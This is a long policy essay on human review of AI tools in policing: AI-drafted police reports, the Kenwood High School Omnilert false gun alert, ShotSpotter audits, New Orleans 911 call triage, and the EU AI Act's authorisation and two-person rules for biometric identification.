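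An older experiment gives a reason not to rely on footage alone. Jones (2017) had participants read an officer's misleading report, watch the footage, or do both in varying order. According to Discover magazine, the report misled people even though the video didn't support it.

Officers also miss errors in drafts. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. None had training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better.

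Even people who write their own statements with AI help may misjudge how reliable the AI is. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write a statement 15 minutes later with help from GPT. Some used the default version, and others one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. Among the default users, those who thought they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. With the protocol, people's sense of clarity matched their recall better. Everyone used AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would have remembered more without it.

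None of these experiments varied how long people waited before checking an AI draft about an incident they had lived through. Adams and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that later information alters memory more easily after a delay. If that holds for drafts, an officer who waits will remember less to check the draft against and be more easily misled by its mistakes.

### Recording the officer's account before the draft

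Several groups have proposed that officers record what they remember before they see other evidence. In *The Illusion of Accuracy*, the technology policy group Upturn calls its two-step version for footage "clean reporting". Pezdek's procedure is to take the officer's account, show the footage, allow revisions and keep both versions with the edits marked. Anchorage's police already require officers who used force to write their account of it before watching the video.

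In *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias*, Stanley (2024) extends the argument to AI drafts. He writes for the ACLU, which opposes such drafts altogether, and wants officers to record their experiences before the AI's version can contaminate their accounts. Otherwise the draft may displace details the officer would have reported, or show a dishonest officer what the camera missed and is therefore safe to lie about. Writing down the reasons for a stop or search also reminds officers of the legal limits on their power.

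Andrew Ferguson is concerned with legal standards such as probable cause. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), he warns that language models may fill factual and legal gaps in an officer's narrative, with the greatest effect in minor cases that get little further investigation. A separate account from the officer would let a court see which grounds for suspicion were the officer's own. The order of writing matters because the draft can be ready before the officer has written anything. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes how the software converts the audio to text within minutes of the encounter.

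The main drawback is the added time. If officers had to write a full report first, they would have little use for the AI. A short voice note would be quicker. If each note took three minutes and an officer filed ten reports a week, the notes would add half an hour. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that saving just tens of minutes a week per officer would make AI drafting worthwhile for many departments, so even a voice note could use up much of the benefit. A department could limit the requirement to arrests, searches and uses of force.

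The note should probably include a few questions. Roscoe, Gough and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of recall methods for high-stress critical incidents in police training*, tested 42 Australian officers immediately after a training scenario. Written statements and structured interviews did equally well on central details such as weapons, but interviews drew out more peripheral details. Asking "What did you see that nobody said aloud?" would target what an audio-based draft leaves out, without suggesting an answer.

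The experiments support watching the footage but give very little reason to watch it before writing. Supporters of watching first reply that officers make mistakes under stress and that footage corrects them, as the Las Vegas police union LVPPA argues in *Why Patrol Officers Should Watch Their BWC Videos*. The evidence supports that claim. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, by Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues, 11 officers writing from memory averaged about nine errors each, one of them major, before they watched their recordings and amended their reports. An AI draft could likewise remind an officer of a name or an exact phrase. But the officers in that study, like the Dutch officers who improved their reports, had written their own accounts before they watched.

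Anderson (2025) notes that some officers also fear that differences between their report and the footage will damage their credibility. Pezdek argues that the two should differ and that a perfect match should arouse suspicion. She is right about memory, but a defence lawyer may still use the differences in court, and an officer who expects that may keep the first account vague.

### One incident on three schedules

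Suppose an officer answers a call at 3 p.m. about a theft from a shop and detains a man outside. The AI draft is ready by 3:30 and has four faults:

- It says the shopkeeper saw the man take the money. On the recording, she says she didn't see who took it.
- It attributes a threat to the man that a bystander shouted from behind the officer.
- It leaves out a friend who walked off with a bag, out of the camera's view.
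- It gives no reason why the officer grabbed the man's wrist. The officer thought he was reaching for a knife.

The table compares a check within an hour, a check at 11 p.m. after several similar calls, and a check three days later. Its entries are inferences from the memory research, because no experiment has tested these schedules. They assume the officer made no earlier account.

| Fault in the draft | Within an hour | End of shift | Three days later |
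|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's statement reversed | Officer probably remembers, and the recording settles it | Memory less reliable, but the recording settles it | Officer may need the recording to notice |
| Threat attributed to the wrong person | Officer probably remembers where the voice came from | Officer may confuse it with a later call | Only the recording might help, if the voices differ clearly |
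| Friend with the bag missing | Officer can add it, if they think about what is missing | Officer is less likely to think of it | Probably lost |
| Reason for grabbing the wrist missing | Officer can explain in detail | Officer probably remembers the knife, with less detail | Officer may remember, but footage or the draft may have altered the explanation |

Delay harms the check on the shopkeeper's words least, because the recording stays the same. An officer who replays it can find that error on any of the three schedules. An officer who only reads the draft is much more likely to find the error when reviewing it within the hour.

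But a check after three days may come too late, even if the officer can still find the error. If the man stays in custody, a judge should normally have ruled on the arrest within 48 hours, and may have relied on the false sentence about the shopkeeper.

A voice note recorded at 3:20 would change the two rows that depend most on memory. If the officer mentioned the friend and the knife, anyone could compare the note with the draft that night or three days later. The note wouldn't help anyone check details the officer forgot to mention, and it wouldn't replace the recording as a check on what people said.

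A department could therefore set separate deadlines for the officer's account and for the check. The officer would record the account as soon as the scene is safe and before opening the draft, then finish checking the draft against both the account and the recording before any of the text goes to a court or prosecutor. The software could keep the draft locked until the officer saves an account. California's law doesn't require officers to record their own account before seeing the draft, so a department would have to add that rule itself. It would also need to check the accounts occasionally, since an officer in a hurry could unlock the draft by recording a single sentence.

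## Weapon alerts and review before police are sent

Gun-detection software searches security camera images for objects that look like firearms. Schools buy it to learn about a gun before anyone fires it. Omnilert, the Virginia company whose product raised the false alarm at Kenwood High School, says it reaches more than 600 schools (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

A rule for reviewing these alerts has to specify how long the review may take and who may see an alert before the review is over.

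### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Omnilert's monitoring staff were the first of two groups to check the image from Kenwood on 20 October 2025. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesman, told The Banner that they verified the image and forwarded it "within seconds" because it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand. The school district's reviewers, who also received a short video, then correctly concluded that it was not a gun.

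| Time | What happened | Who could have prevented the armed response |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert, which goes to 15 people | Omnilert's staff, by rejecting the image |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | These three, if everyone else had waited for them |
| 7:06 to 7:17 | The principal looks at the alert and overlooks the cancellation | The principal, by checking with the safety office |
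| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | The school officer or the precinct, by asking whether the alert was still active |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives | The arriving officers, if they had known about the cancellation |

Under the district's procedure, a cancelled alert requires no further action, and only the safety office notifies the police of a confirmed one. But alerts also reached police employees directly, without any review. Ten of the 15 recipients worked for the police department and five for the school system, according to The Banner's account of a state investigation, and cancelling the alert couldn't remove the picture from their phones.

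The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as another text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after hearing that police had cleared the school grounds.

In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, four students allege that the principal sent the school officer a screenshot of the original alert. If so, that would explain much of what happened, because reviewers can change an alert's status in the software, but a screenshot would still show the original status 13 minutes later.

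By the time police arrived, they were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' timeline. That description would give a dispatcher no reason to look up an AI alert. The complaint says that officers handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, the student with the chips, and the three friends with him. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the complaint's allegation that one officer then said, "It's the Omnilert." At least one officer apparently knew where the report had come from, or guessed after the searches turned up nothing.

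Omnilert and the school district both said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended. Mitchell maintained that the image looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one. Allen, whom police had shown the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips.

The company's defence is reasonable for the software, which is supposed to flag suspicious objects for people to judge. But it is too generous to the product as a whole, because Omnilert also sells the monitoring service, whose staff approved the image, and the notifications, which made the cancellation easy to overlook.

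### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported its findings in November 2025. It found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, with an item extending slightly beyond the fingers, and not to the chip bag alone. It found no racial bias in the detection.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. A finding about the software can't settle that question, because a person decided to call.

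According to the investigation, Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts to the district and fewer than four calls to the police.

Matthews points out that some of the remaining alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the lawsuit goes too far when it treats more than 99% of alerts as false positives. The distinction makes little difference to the police, though, because if they had gone to every alert that reached the district, they would have made more than 100 trips for each alert that needed them.

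The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. A principal who sees that number could reasonably conclude that waiting is reckless. Judging by the district's record, a typical alert is much less likely to involve a real gun, although high-scoring alerts may well be more reliable. Staff who are shown a score should at least also be shown what share of past alerts with that score turned out to involve real guns.

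The inspector general recommended three changes:

- The district's safety office should reconsider how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the same format.
- School executives and police should train on the notification procedure twice a year.

The district accepted the recommendations. It retrained administrators in November 2025, added reminders to its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police department agreed to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. Investigators could not confirm the district's claim that it had trained administrators in person before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance logs.

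Most of these changes depend on people remembering a procedure when they think a student has a gun. The app should help if it keeps the current status on screen next to the enlarged picture. Shortening the list of recipients would do more, since people can't pass on an unreviewed alert they never receive. However, the recommendation is only that the district look at the number of recipients, and the district's published changes don't include a shorter list.

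According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general warned that the school system loses control over the alert notifications once police are involved, and that this can create danger.

*Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. It also recommends requiring the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The organisation represents the students and is suing over the incident, so it is not neutral, but the dispatch check is the best proposal anyone has made about Kenwood because it works whichever of the 15 recipients makes the call.

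It would need two additions. The duty has to fall on whoever sends the cars, because the Kenwood officer called a precinct. The dispatcher should also search for recent alerts at the address whatever the caller says, because a caller may describe a person with a gun without mentioning the software. The caller might have seen a real gun in person, so the dispatcher would have to ask about that rather than let a recent cancellation automatically block a response.

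### Who sees the alert first

Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year as Baltimore County but sends possible weapon alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety there, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts". His team reviews the alert before involving the police. In most cases he can send the principal a picture of the student and ask who it is, then call the parents if the gun was a toy.

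This uses what principals are good at. A principal may recognise a student's face at once, but has no special skill in telling a gun from a chip bag in a blurry picture. Stoddard said his district had had no false positives, but this is hard to compare with Baltimore County's record because Baltimore County is much larger and the two may not count the same things. The case for the Charles County arrangement rests on the reasoning that fewer recipients leave fewer ways to bypass the review.

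A small team can also leave an alert unreviewed if, for example, only three people receive it and all three are on a plane. Kenwood's alert came on a Monday evening, after school hours, and the district still had reviewers available within a minute or two. A district that can't ensure reviewers are available that quickly would need an outside monitoring centre or a rule for what happens when no one answers.

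Some vendors offer their own analysts as the main safeguard and alert the school only after an analyst has approved the image. ZeroEyes, one of Omnilert's competitors, has advertised alerts within three to five seconds of a detection, including the analyst's check. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff approved the picture within seconds, while the district's officials took up to two minutes and rejected it. One incident isn't enough to establish whether the time, the video or luck made the difference, but an analyst who has only seconds can do little more than glance at the image.

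The vendor's analysts are still useful because they remove most of the bad alerts. If a district's own staff had to judge all 10,000 objects in the example above, they would do the job badly or stop doing it. But releasing the alert to everyone after the first check is a mistake when a second check, by better-informed people, will finish two minutes later.

Human reviewers can't help when the software never flags a gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also had Omnilert. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting. The suit also claims that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of a weapon is visible. No court has ruled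 on those claims.

### Gunshot detection

Gunshot detection gives the reviewer more control over whether police are alerted. Microphones on rooftops and street lights pick up a bang, and software estimates where it came from and whether it was gunfire. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and decides whether to send police a gunshot alert. SoundThinking, which sells the best-known system, ShotSpotter, promises that all this takes less than 60 seconds from the shot, which limits the time for review.

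The police therefore shouldn't receive an alert while it is still under review, as the principal did at Kenwood. But the reviewer of a gunshot alert has only a sound to judge by, and officers who reach the scene often find nothing that shows whether it was a gunshot. Chicago's Office of Inspector General found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. New York City's comptroller audited several months in 2022 and 2023 and found that officers confirmed shootings in 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month. In June 2023, they confirmed shootings in 122 of 940 alerts.

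SoundThinking correctly responds that an alert without evidence isn't necessarily a false alarm. People who fire into the air may leave no victim, witness or bullet hole, and may pick up the casings. The audits therefore can't measure how often the reviewers are wrong. The company has claimed 97% accuracy, with false positives below 0.5%, but that figure can understate errors because it relies on police departments to report them, and an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong. The real rate of false alarms could lie almost anywhere between the company's figure and the audits'.

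ShotSpotter appears to have done better on missed shootings. New York's contract set a 90% target for avoiding missed incidents, and the comptroller found that ShotSpotter had met it in nearly every borough. But a shooting can count as missed only if someone learns of it another way, so this figure may also overstate the system's performance.

Whether or not the unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, they show that an alert can pass a review in under a minute without being strong evidence against anyone nearby. The Chicago inspector general found that some officers had counted frequent alerts in an area among their reasons for stopping or searching people there. A review before dispatch can justify sending a car to look, but it doesn't identify whom to stop, and the dispatcher should tell the officers how little the reviewer knew.

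### When seconds matter

The argument against waiting for human review before sending police is serious, because a false alarm frightens people, sometimes badly, but a late response to a gunman can lead to several deaths.

In May 2022, a gunman killed 21 people at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* (Bruggeman, 2022) describes an investigative report on the school's emergency alert system. The report found that teachers had a harder time securing their classrooms quickly because the Wi-Fi was poor and staff had received so many notifications that they had become desensitised to them.

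Uvalde supports both the case for speed and the case for review. The warning needed to arrive sooner, and through a channel that staff hadn't learned to ignore. The earlier notifications there weren't necessarily false, but people would presumably learn to ignore unreviewed gun alerts too, since fewer than one in 100 needs the police.

A school can avoid much of the conflict by separating the steps that an alert can trigger. Omnilert's description of its product for Baltimore County lists locking doors, notifying police and sending alerts as automated responses. The harm from a mistake differs greatly between steps, so the school need not hold them all for review or release them all together. The table shows one way to divide them.

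| Step | When it could start | Cost if there is no gun |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the outside doors | At the alert | A few minutes' inconvenience, though people outside can't get in |
| Look at the live camera picture | At the alert | Almost none |
| Move students away from the area | At the alert, if staff can do it safely | Disruption and some fear |
| Send police to wait near the school | At the alert, if a dispatcher can reliably call them back | Officers' time, and the risk that the recall fails |
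| Send armed officers to confront a person | After a reviewer confirms the gun, or a witness reports one | Possibly a dead or injured student |

The AI Incident Database lists another reported false alarm, an Omnilert alert at Parkville High in November 2025 that led staff to relocate students. The move was disruptive and probably scared some of the students, but it was much less serious than handcuffing.

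The times from Kenwood suggest that reviewing an alert need not delay police much, if at all. The review took about two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If police had set out when the alert came in and taken just as long, the review would have ended about four minutes before they arrived. Police would have lost no time if the reviewers confirmed a gun, and would have made an unnecessary drive if the object was a chip bag. These times come from one evening in one county. A school officer already in the building could reach a student before the review ends, and would need a separate instruction to watch from a distance until the result comes.

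Sending police before the check is done depends on being able to call them back, and at Kenwood the cancellation was not communicated properly. Sending them early would also mean many wasted trips. For a system with Baltimore County's record, it seems better to hold the police until the check is done, provided the check does take two minutes. Where police are half an hour away, an early start makes more sense. The formula in "How to choose a review point and a deadline" weighs the delay from the check against the false alarms.

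Two exceptions would keep the hold from becoming dangerous. It should apply only while the camera image is the sole evidence, so that dispatchers can send police at once if there is a gunshot or a witness calls. It should also end if no reviewer responds within a set time, such as two minutes. The alert could then go to the dispatcher with a plain statement that nobody has checked it, and the officers should hear that too.

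Schools can also cut false alarms by making the detectors less sensitive, but Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, warns in Blad's (2026) *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that they then risk missing weapons. Human review lets a school keep the sensitivity high, though it takes reviewers' time.

### What the laws require

US lawmakers have focused more on getting detectors into schools than on what happens after an alert. In March 2026, Blad found bills in at least three states that would require weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools. Georgia's bill had passed the state House, but the bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island hadn't reached a full vote in either chamber.

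These bills mostly concern entrance detectors that students walk through. Spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles set them off repeatedly, but a member of staff at the entrance can look in the bag. The check takes seconds, and there is normally no reason to call the police before it. Staff can't make the same quick check when a camera on a car park raises an alert, so a law on entrance detectors is a poor model for a law on cameras.

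*Use of AI Firearm Detection Software in Schools*, a model bill for state legislators from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), would let a state education department contract with a vendor whose software detects visible, unholstered firearms on camera. The vendor would have to manage the software through a "constantly monitored operations center" with highly trained analysts who can quickly alert police and school staff to possible threats.

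This clause only requires employing reviewers. The bill doesn't require an analyst to look at an image before anyone receives an alert. Another clause requires the software itself to alert school personnel and first responders, which would allow the alert to go out before any review. The bill sets no review time and doesn't mention cancellations. In the Kenwood case, Omnilert's staff reviewed the image before forwarding it, so the service might well have satisfied the staffing clause, and the police would still have come.

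It is unclear whether any enacted state law on school weapon detection requires a person to confirm an alert before somebody calls the police. A legislature that wanted such a rule could write it in a few lines:

- Nobody may ask police to respond to a camera alert until a designated reviewer has confirmed it, unless there is other evidence of a gun.
- The reviewer has two minutes from the time the software issues the alert.
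- If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the alert goes to the dispatcher, marked as unreviewed.
- Whoever dispatches the police must check the alert's current status first.

The first line covers the software vendor as well as principals and school officers, whom a duty on the vendor alone would leave out. The two-minute figure comes from Kenwood and would need testing elsewhere.

A court could impose a review requirement before a legislature does. Besides damages, the Kenwood students want an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

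### Emergency calls in New Orleans

Software that sorts emergency calls has to guard against the opposite failure, in which help doesn't come. In August 2026 a newspaper reported that New Orleans would use AI instead of people to answer 911 calls. The city's emergency call agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District, objected strongly. According to its response, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, the agency had already used an AI tool for two years, but only for car crashes.

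The tool exists because one crash can produce hundreds of calls. Alex Dizengof of Carbyne, which supplies it, told Government Technology that this happened every rush hour and that someone calling about a heart attack went to the back of the queue.

According to Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI*, the software answers only when all the human operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. Responders have been notified by then. The software tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about that crash. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that any answer except "yes", in any language, sends the caller straight back to a human dispatcher.

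The default is well chosen because a caller who is confused, silent or speaking Vietnamese gets a person, so most misunderstandings by the software lead to a wait in the queue rather than a missed emergency. The location rule also limits the harm from a wrong "yes", since help is already heading to roughly the right place.

The remaining risk is that some callers will truthfully say yes but also know something new, such as that a passenger has stopped breathing or a second car is on fire. Asking only whether they are calling about the crash wouldn't bring that out. The agency could ask "Do you have anything to add about injuries or fire?" and send everyone who does to a dispatcher. Staff could also listen to a sample of the "yes" calls each week, which would be too late to help those callers but would show how often the software had turned away callers with important information.

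## Biometric identification and the European 24-hour and 48-hour limits

Face recognition software measures a face in a picture and compares the measurements with those of faces in a database. If the software makes a mistake, police may get the name of someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people by their faces, voices, gait or other bodily features without their active involvement, usually from a distance. A passport gate doesn't count, because it only checks that travellers match their own passports.

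The Act treats live ("real-time") and later ("post-remote") identification differently. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* illustrates both with a concert. Identification is real-time if software compares every visitor's face with a database as they arrive. It is post-remote if cameras only film the visitors, and police run the software on the footage after the concert to find out who committed an offence there. Holding the footage for a few minutes doesn't turn a live search into a later one. According to the guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place.

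### Approving a search and checking a match

Police may run a search they had no right to run, or a justified search may pick out the wrong person. These errors need different safeguards. A judge who authorises a search in advance can decide whether the police have a good enough reason for it. The match can only be checked after the search, when someone can compare the two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. That comparison doesn't establish whether the search was justified.

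The European Court of Human Rights considered a correct match in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. Police identified him from pictures online, apparently with face recognition, and arrested him there a week later. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Two people checking the match would have confirmed it because it was correct, so only a judge or someone else with the power to refuse the search could have protected him.

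Articles 5(3) and 26(10) of the AI Act cover authorising searches. Only Article 14(5), which covers checking matches, requires human review of the system's output.

### Live searches and the 24-hour limit

Article 5, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces in full, bans live identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
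- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects in certain listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, police can use live biometric identification only where national law allows it. The guidelines confirm this, and also that no country can allow its use to catch a shoplifter.

Under Article 5(3), police must get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. They can install suitable cameras in a railway station without authorisation, but they need it before using the cameras to look for a terrorist they expect to arrive by train. The court or authority may approve only what is necessary and proportionate, with limits on the time, the area and the people sought.

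In an urgent case, police may start using the system before they have authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours at most. Recital 35, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits urgency to cases where getting authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible". According to the guidelines, the 24 hours generally start when the cameras are on and the software makes its first comparison. The authority can use the system's logs to check whether the request came in time.

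The 24-hour limit applies to the request for authorisation, and Article 5(3) sets no deadline for the answer. This makes it weaker than the American 48-hour rule for arrests without a warrant, under which the judge normally has to rule within 48 hours. If police switch on live identification at a station at 8 a.m. on Monday and request authorisation at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, they have met the deadline. If the authority refuses on Wednesday afternoon, the cameras may have scanned passengers for more than two days, because Article 5(3) does not expressly require police to switch the system off while they wait.

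National legislatures can fix this, because the Act leaves the detailed authorisation procedure to them and allows stricter rules. They could give the authority a day to decide and require police to stop if it hasn't answered by then.

### Later searches and the 48-hour limit

Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 26* applies when police use after-the-fact biometric identification to search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. They must request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The paragraph doesn't specify when the 48 hours begin, though the natural reading is that they begin when the search starts.

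The rule is looser than the one for live searches in other ways. Police can search before requesting authorisation without showing that the case was urgent. The crime doesn't have to be on a list of serious offences, but the search must have some link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The authority's decision must be binding and open to review by a court, but the article doesn't require an administrative authority to be independent. That may matter in practice, since the guidelines' discussion of live searches cites an EU court ruling that a public prosecutor who took part in the investigation isn't independent.

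The biggest gap is an exemption for searches that first identify a possible suspect, provided they rest on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. If a private security camera records a burglar whom nobody recognises, police probably don't need authorisation to run the picture through a database to get a name. They probably do need it if they then search stored footage from railway stations to see where that man went. The European Commission lists identifying a burglary suspect in this way as a high-risk use, so the Act's other high-risk rules would still cover the database search. But the exemption removes the authorisation requirement from the step that first connects a name to a crime, where a wrong match can do the most damage.

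There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Police often have a picture but no name, and courts might struggle to consider every such search. A judge also couldn't tell from the request whether the match would be right.

Another weakness of asking for authorisation afterwards, for both live and later searches, is that the authority may already know the result. A search that found a kidnapped child will look necessary, even if the police had little reason to expect it to succeed. To reduce this hindsight bias, a national law could require police to write down their reasons before they start and submit that note unchanged.

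### Confirmation by two people

Article 14(5), the two-person rule for acting on a match, covers both live and later identification.

The check is worth having because even an accurate system produces wrong matches when it scans a large crowd. If 50,000 people walked past a camera and the software wrongly matched one person in 10,000, it would flag about five innocent people, whether or not anyone on the police's list was there.

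How much a second checker adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. If each checker misses one wrong match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss one in 25. A second checker who has seen the first one's approval may add much less. The two are also likely to make some of the same mistakes, because the software is designed to return faces that look like the one in the picture. Police forces could at least hide each checker's answer from the other and mix in pairs of photographs already known not to match.

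Legislatures can use the exception for disproportionate cases to remove the second-person check for police, border and asylum agencies, whose mistakes could lead to detention. For live identification, police can argue that a suspect will be gone before a second trained person has looked. That argument is much weaker for later searches, because the footage will still be available after the check. A legislature that wants an exemption could limit it to urgent live searches.

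| Rule | Question for the person deciding | Errors the rule can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3), live searches | May the police run this search? | A search for a minor crime, or one that covers too large an area or lasts too long | A wrong match in a justified search |
| Article 26(10), later searches | May the police run this search? | A search for a suspect that goes beyond what the investigation needs | A wrong match, including one from an exempt search for a first suspect |
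| Article 14(5), matches | Is this the same person? | A lookalike whom a trained person can tell apart | A convincing lookalike, or a correct match from a search that should never have happened |

### What police must delete after a refusal

If the authority refuses to authorise an urgent live search, police must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. Under the guidelines, this includes captured images, face measurements and technical data. Police must also delete the comparison database if they built it specially for that search. They can keep a database they maintain lawfully for other purposes, and Recital 35 also lets them keep input they acquired legally under another law. If the authority refuses to authorise a later search under Article 26(10), police must stop that search and delete the personal data linked to it.

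Deletion works reasonably well if the only harm so far is that police hold data they shouldn't have. It can't undo an arrest, a home search or a night in a cell, or make officers forget a name. If they have already shown a witness the suspect's photograph, that may have changed the witness's memory. Neither article covers whether police must release someone they found through the biometric search, or whether a court may use evidence that the search led to, so those questions fall to other law.

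Deleting everything could also harm an arrested person, who may need the match and its score to show that the system was wrong. The guidelines let a trustee keep the data while police challenge a refusal, normally without giving the police access. National law should offer the same protection to people who want to challenge their arrest.

The Act doesn't specify what happens if police miss the 24-hour deadline. Presumably the search then falls under the general ban, because it no longer meets the conditions for the exception. "How to choose a review point and a deadline" compares this rule with others for missed deadlines.

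### What applies in December 2026

Article 5(3) has applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification.

In December 2026, police who want to run a live search need authorisation, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. But the AI Act doesn't yet require two people to confirm a live match. For searches of recorded images, none of the 48-hour limit, the two-person rule and Article 26(10)'s ban on adverse decisions based solely on a match applies yet. Police must still follow national law and the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

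For systems on the market before 2 December 2027, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the date forward. According to the amending regulation's preamble, this also covers later copies of the same model. A police force that buys a system in 2029 would therefore apparently still have until August 2030, if the supplier sold the first copy in 2026 and hasn't changed the design.

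The EU said it delayed the deadlines because technical standards weren't ready and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that supervise the Act. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* reports that France, Germany, technology companies and lobbying groups backed the wider simplification plan. The EU's reasons make sense for companies that have to design and certify complex products, but they are less convincing for Articles 26(10) and 14(5), since police don't need a new technical standard to ask a court for permission or have a second person look at a photograph.

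### The argument over a complete ban

Civil liberties campaigners wanted a ban without exceptions. While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* covered a guide that proposed banning both live and later identification in all publicly accessible places, whoever uses it. The guide objected that the system scans everyone "even if only one person is being searched for". Neither authorisation nor a second checker solves that problem, although a judge can restrict the area and time to limit how many people the cameras scan.

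The EU's data protection authorities had also called for a general ban in 2021. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric identification in June 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Police use was one of the hardest issues in the final talks that December. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports that negotiators allowed police use under conditions, although some lawmakers still wanted a complete ban.

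The case for allowing live identification rests on emergencies. In one of the guidelines' examples, a kidnapper is moving a child by car and police have concrete signs of where the car is heading. Police might find the child in time by using live identification, and they would have to define the area and duration of the search. A rule that forbids even this is hard to defend. According to the Act's preamble, live use is particularly intrusive and leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections, but a few narrowly defined public interests outweigh the risks.

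Police investigating an ordinary theft usually have time to get authorisation before searching stored footage and to check a match before acting on it, so the urgency of kidnappings is a much weaker argument for these searches than for live ones. The Act nonetheless regulates them less strictly.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Five months later, Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was innocent. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor picked out Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters,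 and held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU later helped him sue the city.

US police don't have to follow the AI Act, but the case is a useful test of its rules. Article 5(3) wouldn't have helped, because it covers real-time identification and this search took place afterwards.

Article 26(10) probably wouldn't have helped either. Police were trying to identify a first suspect from a picture of the theft, so the exemption would probably have applied. Even if it hadn't, a judge would have had good reason to approve a search for one thief based on one clear crime. The article also bans adverse decisions based solely on a match, but Detroit police could have replied that they had a witness. That would have been a weak answer, because the witness was a contractor who had only compared the same video with a face the software had already picked, but a court might have accepted it.

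Article 14(5) would have had the best chance of preventing Williams's arrest. Williams recalled holding the still next to his face during questioning and telling the detectives that it wasn't him. One of them then said that the computer must have got it wrong. If the difference was that easy to see, two trained people might have noticed it before the arrest. But they would have had only an old licence photograph to compare with a poor still, and a country could have exempted its police from the rule.

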